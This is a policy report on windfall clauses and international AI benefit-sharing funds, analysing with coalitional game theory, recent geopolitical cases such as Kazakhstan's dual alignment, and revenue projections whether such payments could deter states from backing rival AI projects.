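# Windfall clauses and global AI benefit-sharing funds as payments to prevent rival AI projects

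## The problem: who is left out of leading AI projects, and why pay them

A windfall clause is an AI developer's advance promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. A global benefit-sharing fund takes money from AI companies or governments and spends it in countries with little AI industry. Many supporters of these and similar proposals want to spread the gains from AI beyond the firms and states that produce it for reasons of fairness or economic development. Others make a strategic case that a government that can count on a share of the gains from the leading AI project has less reason to build a competing one, or to supply money, minerals or electricity to somebody else's.

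### Who builds the most capable AI

A few companies in the United States and China lead AI development. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a contest between the two countries in which private laboratories hold most of the ability to develop new models and most of the knowledge of what those models can do. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it.

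*TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the figures behind that complaint. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the United States received roughly 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026, China 10%, and all other countries together 18%. That 18% is more than China's share, but it is split among many countries. Researchers are concentrated in the same two countries. Of more than 10,000 people who published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, three-quarters worked for employers there.

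Catching up is hard, and money alone does not remove the obstacles. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how single companies control critical parts of the chip supply chain, such as ASML for the lithography machines that chipmakers need and Nvidia for advanced chip design. Countries also lose talent. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022.

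People in most countries can still use the leading models, but this gives them no control over the models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The US government later lifted the restriction, but every government that relied on American models had seen how quickly it could lose them. Some of these governments now want national models, and some analysts urge them to pool their resources and build frontier models (the most capable kind) together. Other governments are looking for a position in the supply chain that would make the United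 States reluctant to cut them off.

### Shared projects, rivals and outside options

In this report, a *shared project* is any AI project that several states or firms support together. The term also covers agreements to limit AI projects, since these too depend on many parties keeping to them. No full-scale shared project exists at the frontier, but the proposed designs differ a good deal in what they offer states other than the United States and China.

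*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an American-led partnership in which allied governments, large technology companies and institutional investors split the cost of developing advanced AI. Allies would also contribute resources, such as British and Canadian researchers, and the partnership might advance faster than rival projects. The paper lists joint decision-making, access and benefit-sharing among the disadvantages of the arrangement. These disadvantages to the United States are what allies would count as their reward for joining.

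*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has a different aim. It proposes a coalition of states, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone, including its own members, from advancing toward AI far beyond human ability. The two countries would at first be the only members of the executive council, but other states with significant power or leverage over AI development could join them. Most coalition members would take on the obligations without a seat on the council. A third design puts all frontier development into one global project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) doubts that states would want this, because the project could become powerful compared with any single state that had signed up to it.

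A *rival project* is an AI effort that a state, firm or group builds or backs outside the shared project. *Defection* means leaving the shared project, or refusing to join it, to build or back a rival. A party's *outside option* is what it can get by staying out or leaving.

Suppose a state expects gains worth 6 from a shared project and gains worth 10 from helping a rival. A payment of 5 makes staying worth more, 11 against 10, provided that the state forfeits the money if it defects. If it can keep the money either way, the comparison is 11 against 15, and it still gains more by helping the rival. The same test applies to groups, since two states that would each stay if they had to act alone may do better by leaving together. In game theory, the *core* is the set of ways to divide the gains that leave no group better off outside. A leading state can also make leaving less attractive, for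 instance by withholding chips.

Kazakhstan accepted two such offers in 2026. In June its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the country up in Washington to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals. Three weeks later Kazakhstan joined 28 other countries in founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative based in Shanghai. In late October it was still the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories to belong to both, as Assel Bitabar noted in RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

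Kazakhstan wanted something from both the United States and China. Bitabar writes that both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and that the first started late because the government had to wait for an American export licence. An American developer in partnership with Nvidia plans a $10 billion data centre complex in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz, with 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) reports that Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, by local officials' count, and that China also offers the hope of a voice in setting AI standards. Both powers have a use for Kazakhstan's critical minerals and cheap electricity.

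Washington responded by attaching a condition. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed a looser American statement on AI. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the letter's central line, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it. By October the department was publicly ruling out as trusted partners any countries "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence," according to Fortune. Kazakhstan did not visibly yield, and in November *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) still described two partnerships.

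These terms fit the case only loosely. Neither body trains frontier models, and Pax Silica does not bind its members, so Kazakhstan broke no rule by joining both. But the case illustrates what defection would look like for most states. A country of 21 million people is unlikely to build its own frontier model, but it can supply minerals and power to someone else's effort and formally join it. The United States did not get exclusivity from its offer because at first nobody had made exclusivity a term of the deal.

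Other governments are in a similar position. Indonesia has joined the Chinese organisation and wants to be part of both groups, and Singapore is considering membership, according to AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs* (2026). In Saudi Arabia, the startup Humain has launched a platform built on a Chinese company's open model, while the kingdom has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls such states "swing countries". They have bargaining power because both the US and China want to work with them, and they would lose some of it if either country lost interest.

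### What could be shared, and for what purpose

*Benefit sharing* means deliberate efforts to spread AI's gains across borders. Dennis and colleagues identify three forms: sharing the inputs to AI production, the AI systems themselves, and the profits.

The first form of benefit-sharing is access to development resources, such as computing power, data, technical training, and information about how developers train their models. A group of states could share a pool of computing power, much as European states pooled resources for particle physics at CERN, or donors could subsidise cloud computing for developers in poorer countries. The second form is access to finished AI systems, through applications, interfaces that let other software call on a model, or open models that anyone can download. The third form is financial proceeds, where a company gives up part of its profits or a government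 gives up part of its tax revenue. Recipients might get the money as cash, as shares in AI companies, or through a global fund.

The three kinds of benefit differ in how they affect the risk of a rival project. Sharing chips and know-how can make the recipient more grateful, but it can also make it better able to pursue its own project, which would need both. A provider can cut off access to a hosted model, which gives it leverage over the recipient but also gives the recipient a reason to look for something more secure. The provider has no such leverage once the recipient has downloaded an open model. Money is the most flexible of the three for recipients, as Clare, Manning and Dennis observe in their summary of the report, but it may not satisfy a country that wants a part in developing AI. Recipients can also spend it on chips for a rival project.

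Dennis and colleagues group the reasons for sharing under three motives. One is inclusive growth, because AI may enrich wealthy countries first and erode poorer countries' advantage in labour-intensive work. Another is technological self-determination, meaning a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan appealed to this motive in Shanghai in July when he said, as quoted by RUSI, "No country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence."

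The remaining motive is geopolitical. Frontier states, meaning countries that host developers of the most capable models, might share benefits to win allies, to draw other countries into common safety standards, or to strengthen shared defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. They might also share benefits to make a race less intense, on the argument that fewer states will take risks to avoid losing if losing is less harmful. A state without frontier developers could then gain more by cutting its own AI investment and taking a share of the proceeds than by entering a dangerous race that it would probably lose. Dennis and colleagues caution that the promise to share must be credible, and that some kinds of technology sharing could intensify a race by helping a lagging state get close to the leader.

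The geopolitical motive for these payments is in tension with recipients' wish for self-determination. The obvious way to make a payment prevent rival projects is to stop it if the recipient backs one. But Dennis and colleagues warn that terms restricting the development of competing models could undermine a recipient's ability to build its own technology. They also worry that a frontier state might break its word after the recipient had come to depend on the money. A government aware of both risks could reasonably ask for a higher payment or decline.

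### Fair payments and stabilizing payments

Fairness is a separate reason to pay. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to it directly. Their five arguments are based on human rights, the duty to do good, the luck of where a person is born, the worldwide stock of knowledge on which inventors draw, and injustice in the global economy. None of these arguments depends on what excluded people might do if they weren't paid, or on which bloc their government has joined.

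The two reasons can therefore favour different recipients. On the human-rights argument, the strongest claims belong to the one person in ten who lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day. But a very poor state with an unreliable power grid and no data centres can do little for a rival project. Paying its citizens may be just, but it would barely affect the stability of a shared project. The United Arab Emirates is nearly the opposite case. Dennis and colleagues mention it, with France and Canada, as a country whose companies were pursuing frontier AI in January 2025. A payment that kept it inside a shared project might matter a great deal for stability, and would be hard to defend on grounds of need. Paying states according to their ability to threaten a shared project also rewards them for developing that ability.

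The proposals have moved between these purposes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a windfall clause in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed the idea in a 2020 report, *The Windfall Clause*, whose subtitle refers to distributing AI's benefits for the common good. Later proposals went beyond company pledges to dividends and public funds. Clare and colleagues describe one, an "AI Growth Bond", that would acquire shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. In 2024 the United Nations' advisory body on AI called for a global fund to build AI capacity, citing development and self-determination as reasons.

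Whether any such payment could keep states and groups from backing a rival depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Does a shared project need money from outside, or can its members hold together by dividing their own gains well?
2. Would the company or state that promised the money still pay once it had won?
3. Does the prospect of a shared prize slow an AI race or speed it up?
4. Who receives the payment, and what must they do, or refrain from doing, to keep it?
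5. Is the sum large enough, and does it arrive early enough, to outweigh what a rival can offer?

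## When a shared project needs money from outside

The members of a shared project can sometimes hold it together by dividing the gains well. But if they could earn too much in smaller groups, no division will keep them all in, and someone outside the project has to pay them to stay.

### The core and the cost of stability

A *coalitional game* consists of a set of players and a value v(S) for every group S of players, which is the most that the group could earn on its own. The players here are states, firms or blocs of states. The *grand coalition*, N, is the group that contains all of them. If the members of S together receive less than v(S), they can leave, share v(S) among themselves and all be better off. The core is the set of divisions of v(N) that give no group a reason to do this. In some games the core is empty, so some group would gain by leaving however the players divide v(N).

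Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, asked how much money it would take to stabilise such a game. In their model, an outside party offers the players an extra sum, Δ, if they all stay together. This raises the value of the grand coalition to v(N) + Δ, while every smaller group can still earn only what it could before. The *cost of stability* is the smallest Δ that gives the enlarged game a non-empty core, and it is zero if the original game already had one.

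Finding this sum is a linear programme, a standard type of minimisation problem. Write pᵢ for the share of player i. The task is to choose the shares and Δ so that Δ is as small as possible, subject to these conditions:

- Δ ≥ 0, and pᵢ ≥ 0 for every player i.
- The shares of all players add up to v(N) + Δ, the project's gains plus the outside money.
- For every group S, the shares of its members add up to at least v(S).

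### A project with three blocs

Suppose that three blocs of states, A, B and C, run an AI project that yields 100. Any two of them could make 80 without the third, and one alone would make nothing. Staying together is the most productive arrangement, since a split would yield only 80 in all. But every pair must receive at least 80, so if a, b and c are the three shares,

a + b ≥ 80, a + c ≥ 80, b + c ≥ 80.

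Adding the three conditions counts each bloc's share twice, so the shares must total at least half of 240, or 120. The project yields only 100, so an outside payer has to supply at least 20. That is enough, because each bloc can then have 40 and each pair 80, so the cost of stability is 20.

Without that money, someone can always make a better offer, whatever the deal. If A and B take 40 each and leave C with 20, C can propose a rival project to B in which B gets 45 and C gets 35. That would leave A with nothing, so A can offer C 40 and keep 40. B would then get nothing and could start bidding in turn.

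If a pair can make only 60, the same addition gives a total need of 90, and the blocs have 100. An equal split gives each bloc 33.3 and each pair 66.7, so nobody gains by leaving and no outside money is necessary. In general, the three blocs need one and a half times what a pair can make, so they need outside money only when a pair can make more than 66.7. If a pair could make the full 100, with the third bloc adding nothing, the total needed would be 150.

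That is the worst case for three players, provided that separate groups can always earn at least as much in total by merging. Under the same condition, Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2018) prove in *Bounds on the Cost of Stabilizing a Cooperative Game* that with n players the total needed is at most √n times what the grand coalition earns. For 25 players, the limit is five times the coalition's earnings. If the players are interchangeable, the total is always less than twice those earnings.

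Real members are not interchangeable. Suppose B and C can make nothing without A, perhaps because A controls the supply of chips, but A can still make 80 with either of them. The project is now stable without outside money, but only if A receives at least 60 and neither of the others receives more than 20. Bachrach and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a group either succeeds completely or gets nothing. The core is then empty unless at least one member is indispensable, in which case the indispensable members take everything. An indispensable supplier can therefore reduce the outside money needed to hold a project together, but the division is then very unequal.

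The method also works for shared costs, which matter because AI projects spend heavily before they earn. In an example from the 2018 paper, three hospitals need X-ray equipment. A $9 million machine would serve all three, and a $5 million machine would serve two. However the three split the $9 million, some two of them would pay at least $6 million together, so they would rather buy the smaller machine. The mayor solves the problem by contributing $3 million, although $1.5 million would have been enough.

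### What a windfall clause can and cannot repair

A windfall clause that pays members out of the project's own profits only re-divides the 100. If pairs can make 80 on their own, the members need 120 between them to stay, so no such clause will hold the project together, whatever share of the profits it gives away.

If pairs can make 60, the clause is useful. Say the developer is based in A and the profits arrive there first. If A keeps everything, B and C will leave and make 60 together. They stay only if they receive at least 60 between them, so A can keep no more than 40. The same limit applies to B and C, so each must receive at least 20. A windfall clause could set out such a split before anyone knows how large the profits will be.

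A clause can also destabilise a project. Suppose it sends 20 of the 100 to poor countries that belong to none of the blocs. That may be just, but it leaves the members 80 to share, and they need 90 to ensure that no pair would do better by leaving, so they can give away at most 10. The problem disappears if a breakaway project would also owe a fifth of its gains. A pair that left would then keep 48 of its 60, so the three blocs would need only 72 of the 80 they have.

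Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes combining a re-division of gains with a penalty. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would found the project with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, four countries essential to the semiconductor supply chain. Members would invest, receive equity and ban frontier training runs outside the project. Non-members in good standing would also receive equity, and all others would lose AI-related trade. The equity is a claim on the project's own gains, so it cannot make up a shortfall. The trade ban could remove the shortfall by lowering what a breakaway group would earn. If it cut a pair's earnings from 80 to 66, the three blocs in the example would need no outside money.

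### Who counts as an outside payer

Money comes from outside if it is not already part of the project's gains and the payer is not one of the parties that might leave. Whether a payment qualifies therefore depends on who counts as a member of the coalition.

The profits of a developer that runs the shared project are already part of the 100. But suppose the shared project is an agreement among three states not to build frontier AI. A developer in a fourth country, which has not signed, promises the three states a share of its profits for as long as they all comply. This is new money for the three states, so such a windfall clause could supply the missing 20. The developer might agree if it expected a rival project to cost it more than the payment.

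A non-member state can also be an outside payer, unless it would be a useful partner in a rival project. A state with spare electricity and capital is better treated as a fourth player, and the others may have to pay it. A philanthropy is clearly an outsider, unless its wealth consists of shares in the project's developer. A chip supplier could sell to the project at a discount, but it may have little interest in preventing a rival, since two competing projects may buy more chips than one. It might do more for stability by refusing to sell to groups that leave.

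The best-developed account of why an outsider would pay comes from research on climate treaties. Ansink and Withagen (2016), in *Members, Joiners, Free-Riders, Supporters*, model countries that stay out of a coalition but pay it so that others will join. These "supporters" pay only if the money makes a larger coalition stable and leaves them better off than they would be with the largest coalition that is stable without support. Under mild assumptions about costs and benefits, supporters exist in equilibrium and everyone gains, including the countries that neither join nor pay.

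Something similar happens in peacekeeping, where a few countries send troops and others contribute money. But Ansink and Withagen knew of no climate treaty that had received financial support from non-participants. They suggest that many treaties asked countries to do only what they would have done anyway, so outside support would have changed nothing. Outsiders would have just as little reason to pay for an AI agreement among states that did not intend to build or back a rival.

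Outsiders may also wait for each other to pay. If ten states would each gain 5 from the three blocs staying together, their combined gain is 50, well above the 20 required. But none would pay 20 alone, and each would prefer the other nine to pay.

An outsider may want to hold a coalition together even if its members would earn more apart. *Subsidies, Stability, and Restricted Cooperation in Coalitional Games*, by Meir, Rosenschein and Malizia, describes three companies that can earn $12 million from a joint advertising campaign. Two of them could earn $10 million as a pair, and any company could earn $4 million alone, so a split would bring in $14 million. A subsidy of $2 million would keep all three together, but because the companies earn more apart, it makes sense only if the split would hurt someone else. That could be true of AI, if competing projects endanger people who belong to neither.

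### Why the payment has to depend on staying

In the introduction's example, a single state that could keep its payment either way still gained by helping a rival, and the same holds for groups. Suppose an outside payer gives each of the three blocs 10 whatever it does. The blocs have 130 if they stay together, but a pair that leaves has 100, its own 80 plus two payments of 10. To keep every pair from leaving, the three blocs need 150, so they are still 20 short. Larger payments of this kind do not help, because money that a bloc keeps after leaving raises the value of leaving as much as the value of staying.

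Paying by project instead of by member would be worse, because blocs could collect more grants by splitting into separate projects. If a fund gives 20 to any AI project, however many blocs take part, all three together have 120 and a pair has 100. The total needed is again 150, so the shortfall grows from 20 to 30. Bachrach and colleagues give an example with two players who earn 1 together and nothing apart, and so need no subsidy to stay together. If every group's value rises by 2, the players have 3 together but could have 2 each on their own.

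In the 2009 model, the whole payment stops if any group leaves, even for members who stayed. A gentler rule can backfire. Suppose the outside payer divides the 20 equally among three blocs and, when one leaves, keeps paying the other two their 6.7 each. Those two would then have 93.3 between them, against 80 in the full project, so they would have a reason to push the third bloc out.

### Lowering the value of leaving

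A coalition can also be stable without a subsidy. Meir and colleagues point out that leaving may be costly, or that some groups may be unable to organise a departure. In the three-bloc example, a cost of 13.3 for any pair that leaves reduces its earnings from 80 to 66.7, which is just enough to keep the three together. A subsidy would have to be 20 to have the same effect, and somebody would have to pay it every time the blocs stayed together. If a penalty deters everyone from leaving, nobody has to pay it, but someone must be able to impose it on states that have already left.

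The risk that a rival project will fail can also remove the need for a subsidy. *Taxation and Stability in Cooperative Games* (Zick, Polukarov and Jennings, 2013) considers partners who may drop out of a breakaway group, which reduces the group's expected earnings. If a rival project needs two blocs, and each has an independent 9% chance of failing to deliver, the project's expected value falls from 80 to about 66 (80 × 0.91 × 0.91). The full project is then stable without a subsidy.

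With AI, leaving could also start a dangerous race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sketches a model in which two states or blocs either cooperate or race to develop AI as fast as they can, at some risk to themselves. In the three-bloc example, a one-in-six chance that leaving ends in disaster and earns the pair nothing would lower the value of their rival project from 80 to 66.7. If the pair also lost 120 of what it already had in the disaster, a one-in-fifteen chance would have the same effect. The relevant risk is the extra risk that the leavers themselves believe leaving would add, so a government that thinks the danger is imaginary will still value its rival project at 80.

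### Where the model stops

These calculations assume that all gains are *transferable*, meaning that enough money can make up for any other loss. A government that wants its own model for security or national independence might not give it up for any amount of money, or might want more than anyone would pay. Bachrach and colleagues left games with non-transferable gains to future work.

They also assume that everybody keeps their promises. Ansink and Withagen concede that in their model a country could "take the money and run" by joining, collecting its payment and then refusing to do its part. The payer may also default.

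The values assigned to breakaway groups are also guesses. A coalition of 25 members contains more than 33 million possible groups, and nobody has reliable figures for even the obvious ones. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers" pool the early stages of model training and focus on areas where they don't need to match the largest developers' scale. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across all of AI technology. They can both be right, but neither paper is enough to determine whether such a group's project would be worth 60 or 80.

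A further difficulty is that a group's value may depend on what everyone else does after it leaves. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) describes how strongly this affects results in the theory of climate treaties. If a country that leaves can expect the others to keep cutting emissions, it benefits from their cuts without making its own, and in the classic models with identical countries only two or three stay in. If it expects the whole treaty to collapse, a treaty that includes everyone can hold. More realistically, a country would expect some, but not all, of the others to follow it out.

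As with a climate treaty, a bloc that leaves an agreement to limit AI can benefit from the others' restraint. Suppose three blocs can make 100 together and any pair can make only 60, but a bloc that leaves alone gets 35 because it can go ahead while the other two hold back. Each bloc then needs at least 35 to stay, or 105 in total, so a coalition that was stable is now 5 short. If the other two would abandon the agreement as soon as they noticed, and the leaver would get only 10, an equal split of the 100 is stable again. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes a related point about agreements that rely on verification alone. One side can easily break out suddenly, but the other can respond immediately by abandoning the agreement too, which limits the defector's head start.

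Grabisch and colleagues find that a charge for leaving can make a larger coalition stable. They add that the charge can also be seen as the price of keeping a country whose presence encourages others to join. Such a country may therefore be worth more to the coalition than its own contribution.

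## How a windfall clause would collect money

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues worked out how such a promise could operate, from the contract to the payment. They wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, and OpenAI was among their funders. Their numbers were illustrative, and they said they were "not very confident" that companies should adopt a clause.

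### The contract

The contract is between a *signatory*, which promises part of its profits, and a *distributor*, which receives the money and spends it or passes it on. Any organisation that builds or uses AI capable of earning windfall profits could sign, including a state or a university. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on private companies because these companies lead AI development.

Under a windfall clause, a company owes money only if its profits for the year exceed the trigger, a set share of gross world product (GWP), which is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues chose a share over a dollar figure because profits that look enormous today might be ordinary in a much larger economy. A body such as the World Bank would supply the estimate of GWP. Profit means income before income tax. All of a company's profits count, including those of its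 subsidiaries, so nobody has to decide which profits came from AI.

*The Windfall Clause* says much less about who should get the money. It sets four criteria for the distributor: do as much good as possible with each dollar, guard against misuse, give the intended beneficiaries some say, and be acceptable to the companies that pay. None of these concerns whether a recipient's government supports a rival project. One of the paper's sketches, a "Windfall Trust", comes close to a universal basic income. But the paper leaves open whether every state or every person should get an equal share, or whether poorer states should come first.

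### The rates

The rates work like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its bracket. The dollar amounts below use the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projection for world output in 2026, which is $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates (*Statistical Appendix*, 2026).

| Annual profits as a share of GWP | In 2026 dollars | Rate on profits in the bracket |
|---|---|---|
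| Up to 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

Take a company whose profits equal 2% of GWP, or about $2.53 trillion. It owes nothing on the first 0.1%, then 1% of the next 0.9%, then 20% of the last 1%:

(0 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.209% of GWP.

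In 2026 that would be about $264 billion, just over a tenth of the company's profits. Nearly all of it would come from the 20% bracket. A company whose profits equaled 1% of GWP would owe $11.4 billion, less than a hundredth of those profits.

The low rate in the second bracket roughly matches what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. It serves mainly as practice, letting the distributor set up its procedures while little money is at stake. A company that has already paid small sums will also find it harder to deny later that the contract binds it. The total owed rises smoothly, so earning one more dollar never makes the company poorer.

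### Reasons to sign early

A windfall clause appeals to companies mainly because the promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, which they assume for simplicity would continue forever. At a discount rate of 10% a year, those payments are worth $64.9 billion in 2019, so a 1% chance of owing them has an expected cost of $649 million. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $447 million that year.

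A company would start to benefit as soon as it signed. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and some care about how their employer behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. They also expect governments to be slower to tax or seize a company that has promised to share its profits, partly because other countries would object to losing their share.

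One of their precedents comes from the development of the atomic bomb, when the Belgian company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made so much money from Congolese uranium that its profits became a political liability. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars for social welfare. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the company's profits.

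The cost of signing is low only if the payments are distant or unlikely. If the same payments began ten years after signing instead of 41, a 1% chance of owing them would cost about $17 billion, and a 10% chance about $170 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues treat the project as urgent because a company that expects a windfall has much less reason to sign. They also take a signature as evidence that the company's managers do not expect a windfall soon. This is a problem for any plan to hold a coalition together with the money, because the companies most willing to sign may be the least likely to pay.

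### Whether directors may promise the money

A company's directors owe duties to its shareholders, who might object to giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware, where more major American corporations are incorporated than in any other state. Delaware law allows companies to give to charity, and under the *business judgment rule* its courts rarely second-guess directors who believe a decision serves the company, even if the only benefit is goodwill.

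The gift must still be reasonable. The courts use the federal tax code as a guide, which let companies deduct gifts of up to 10% of taxable income. In the only Delaware case on this question, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the parties disagreed about whether a company's donations to a museum were worth 7% of its net income or 15% to 17%. The court approved the settlement without deciding which figure was right.

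Under the illustrative schedule, a company with profits of 2% of GWP would owe slightly more than 10% of those profits, and one with profits of 10% of GWP would owe 18%. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost at the time of signing. They compare the promise to stock options. In 2005 Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that later brought in more than $5.3 billion before tax, although the company had been worth only $100 million earlier that year. The grant was probably appropriate when Facebook made it, even though it looks wildly excessive in hindsight.

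This reasoning is persuasive for a company with a remote chance of a windfall, but less so for today's leading AI companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Shareholders who pay that much presumably expect very large profits, so promising to give some of those profits away would have a substantial expected cost.

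Chinese developers would face different rules. Under China's company law, companies are to "bear social responsibilities", but O'Keefe and colleagues regard this as an aspiration that courts do not enforce. They say they are not experts in Chinese law.

### How far away the first payment is

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. Annualized revenue is an informal measure that extends the revenue of a recent period, such as a month, to a full year. The $50 billion is about 0.04% of GWP. Even if OpenAI had no costs, it would need 2.5 times as much revenue to reach the trigger and 25 times as much to reach the 20% bracket.

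Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would owe anything under a windfall clause, because both made operating losses. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic came closer to breaking even, with revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million.

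OpenAI would be unlikely to owe a payment in 2030 even if it met its own revenue forecast. In February it projected revenue of more than $280 billion for that year (Ghaffary 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). The IMF's projections imply world output of about $151 trillion in 2030, which puts the trigger at $151 billion in profit. OpenAI would need a profit margin of 54% to reach that on $280 billion of revenue. At a margin of 20%, which O'Keefe and colleagues call unusually high, it would earn $56 billion.

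Revenue could grow much faster than that. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Anthropic accounted for about $65 billion of the $105 billion. Suppose a company starting from $65 billion in mid-2026 triples its revenue every year and keeps a fifth of it as profit. It would cross the trigger in 2029 and owe about $2 billion. It would owe $9 billion in 2030 and about $330 billion in 2031, when its profits would reach 2% of projected GWP and its revenue would equal a tenth of it.

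Recent revenue figures give this scenario mixed support. OpenAI's annualized revenue barely moved between September and November. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, but 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple its revenue in a year. A first payment before 2030 is therefore possible, but it would probably be small. Even if growth stayed extraordinary, payments in the hundreds of billions would not come until the 2030s. A government deciding now whether to back a rival project would have only a promise of future payment to weigh against what the rival offers.

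The dollar amount that a company must earn to trigger the clause rises if AI makes the whole world economy grow faster. It also depends on how world output is measured. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices between countries, the IMF puts world output in 2026 at $222.8 trillion, which would make the trigger $223 billion instead of $126 billion. The contract would have to specify which measure to use.

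A lower trigger would start payments sooner, but it would apply to ordinary commercial success. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of gross world product, so a trigger of 0.05% would have made it pay without any breakthrough in AI. A lower trigger would also raise the expected cost to companies, making them more reluctant to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that their clause may never produce a payment, and want other policies to deal with less extreme outcomes.

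### Keeping profits out of reach

A company that expected to owe $264 billion might try to avoid paying by assigning profits to a parent or sister company that had not signed. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues propose binding the parent company and adding together the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. The company should not be able to escape by paying the money to shareholders first either, at least if the clause is legally binding, because a Delaware company must take account of its debts before it pays dividends.

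A company could also try to avoid the clause by selling its valuable AI systems to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price counts as profit. If the systems are worth several trillion dollars, the seller owes a share of the price and gains nothing by avoiding later payments. But this reply fails if the sale comes early. A company could sell a promising system for $100 billion, stay below the trigger, and let the buyer keep everything the system later earned. To prevent this, the contract could require any buyer to sign as well.

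A company could also reduce its payments by shifting profits between years. If it earns 2% of GWP in one year and nothing in the next, it owes 0.209% of GWP. If it can spread the same profits evenly over both years, it owes 0.009% each year, less than a tenth as much in total. Applying the brackets to average profits over several years would remove the incentive to shift income between them, but it would also reduce what a company owed after a single exceptional year.

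Reinvestment is harder to address because it is often legitimate. A company in a close race may spend everything it earns on researchers and computing power, and report no profit for years while its position becomes more valuable. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to Forlini. O'Keefe and colleagues want signatories to be able to keep investing, since a clause that weakened them would help competitors that had not signed. However, a more generous allowance for investment would delay payment.

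### When the gains go to someone else

The developer of an AI system may not be the company that profits most from it. Valenti (2026), in *The Intelligence Dividend*, traces the companies behind Stargate Abilene, a data-centre campus in Texas. A consortium owns the buildings, Crusoe operates them, Oracle leases the campus and supplies the Nvidia chips, and OpenAI rents the computing power from Oracle. If chips or electricity are scarcer than good models, much of what customers pay OpenAI will end up as profit for its suppliers. Chipmakers and cloud companies could sign windfall clauses too, but the definition of a signatory covers organisations that build or use AI and would need widening to include a company that only makes chips.

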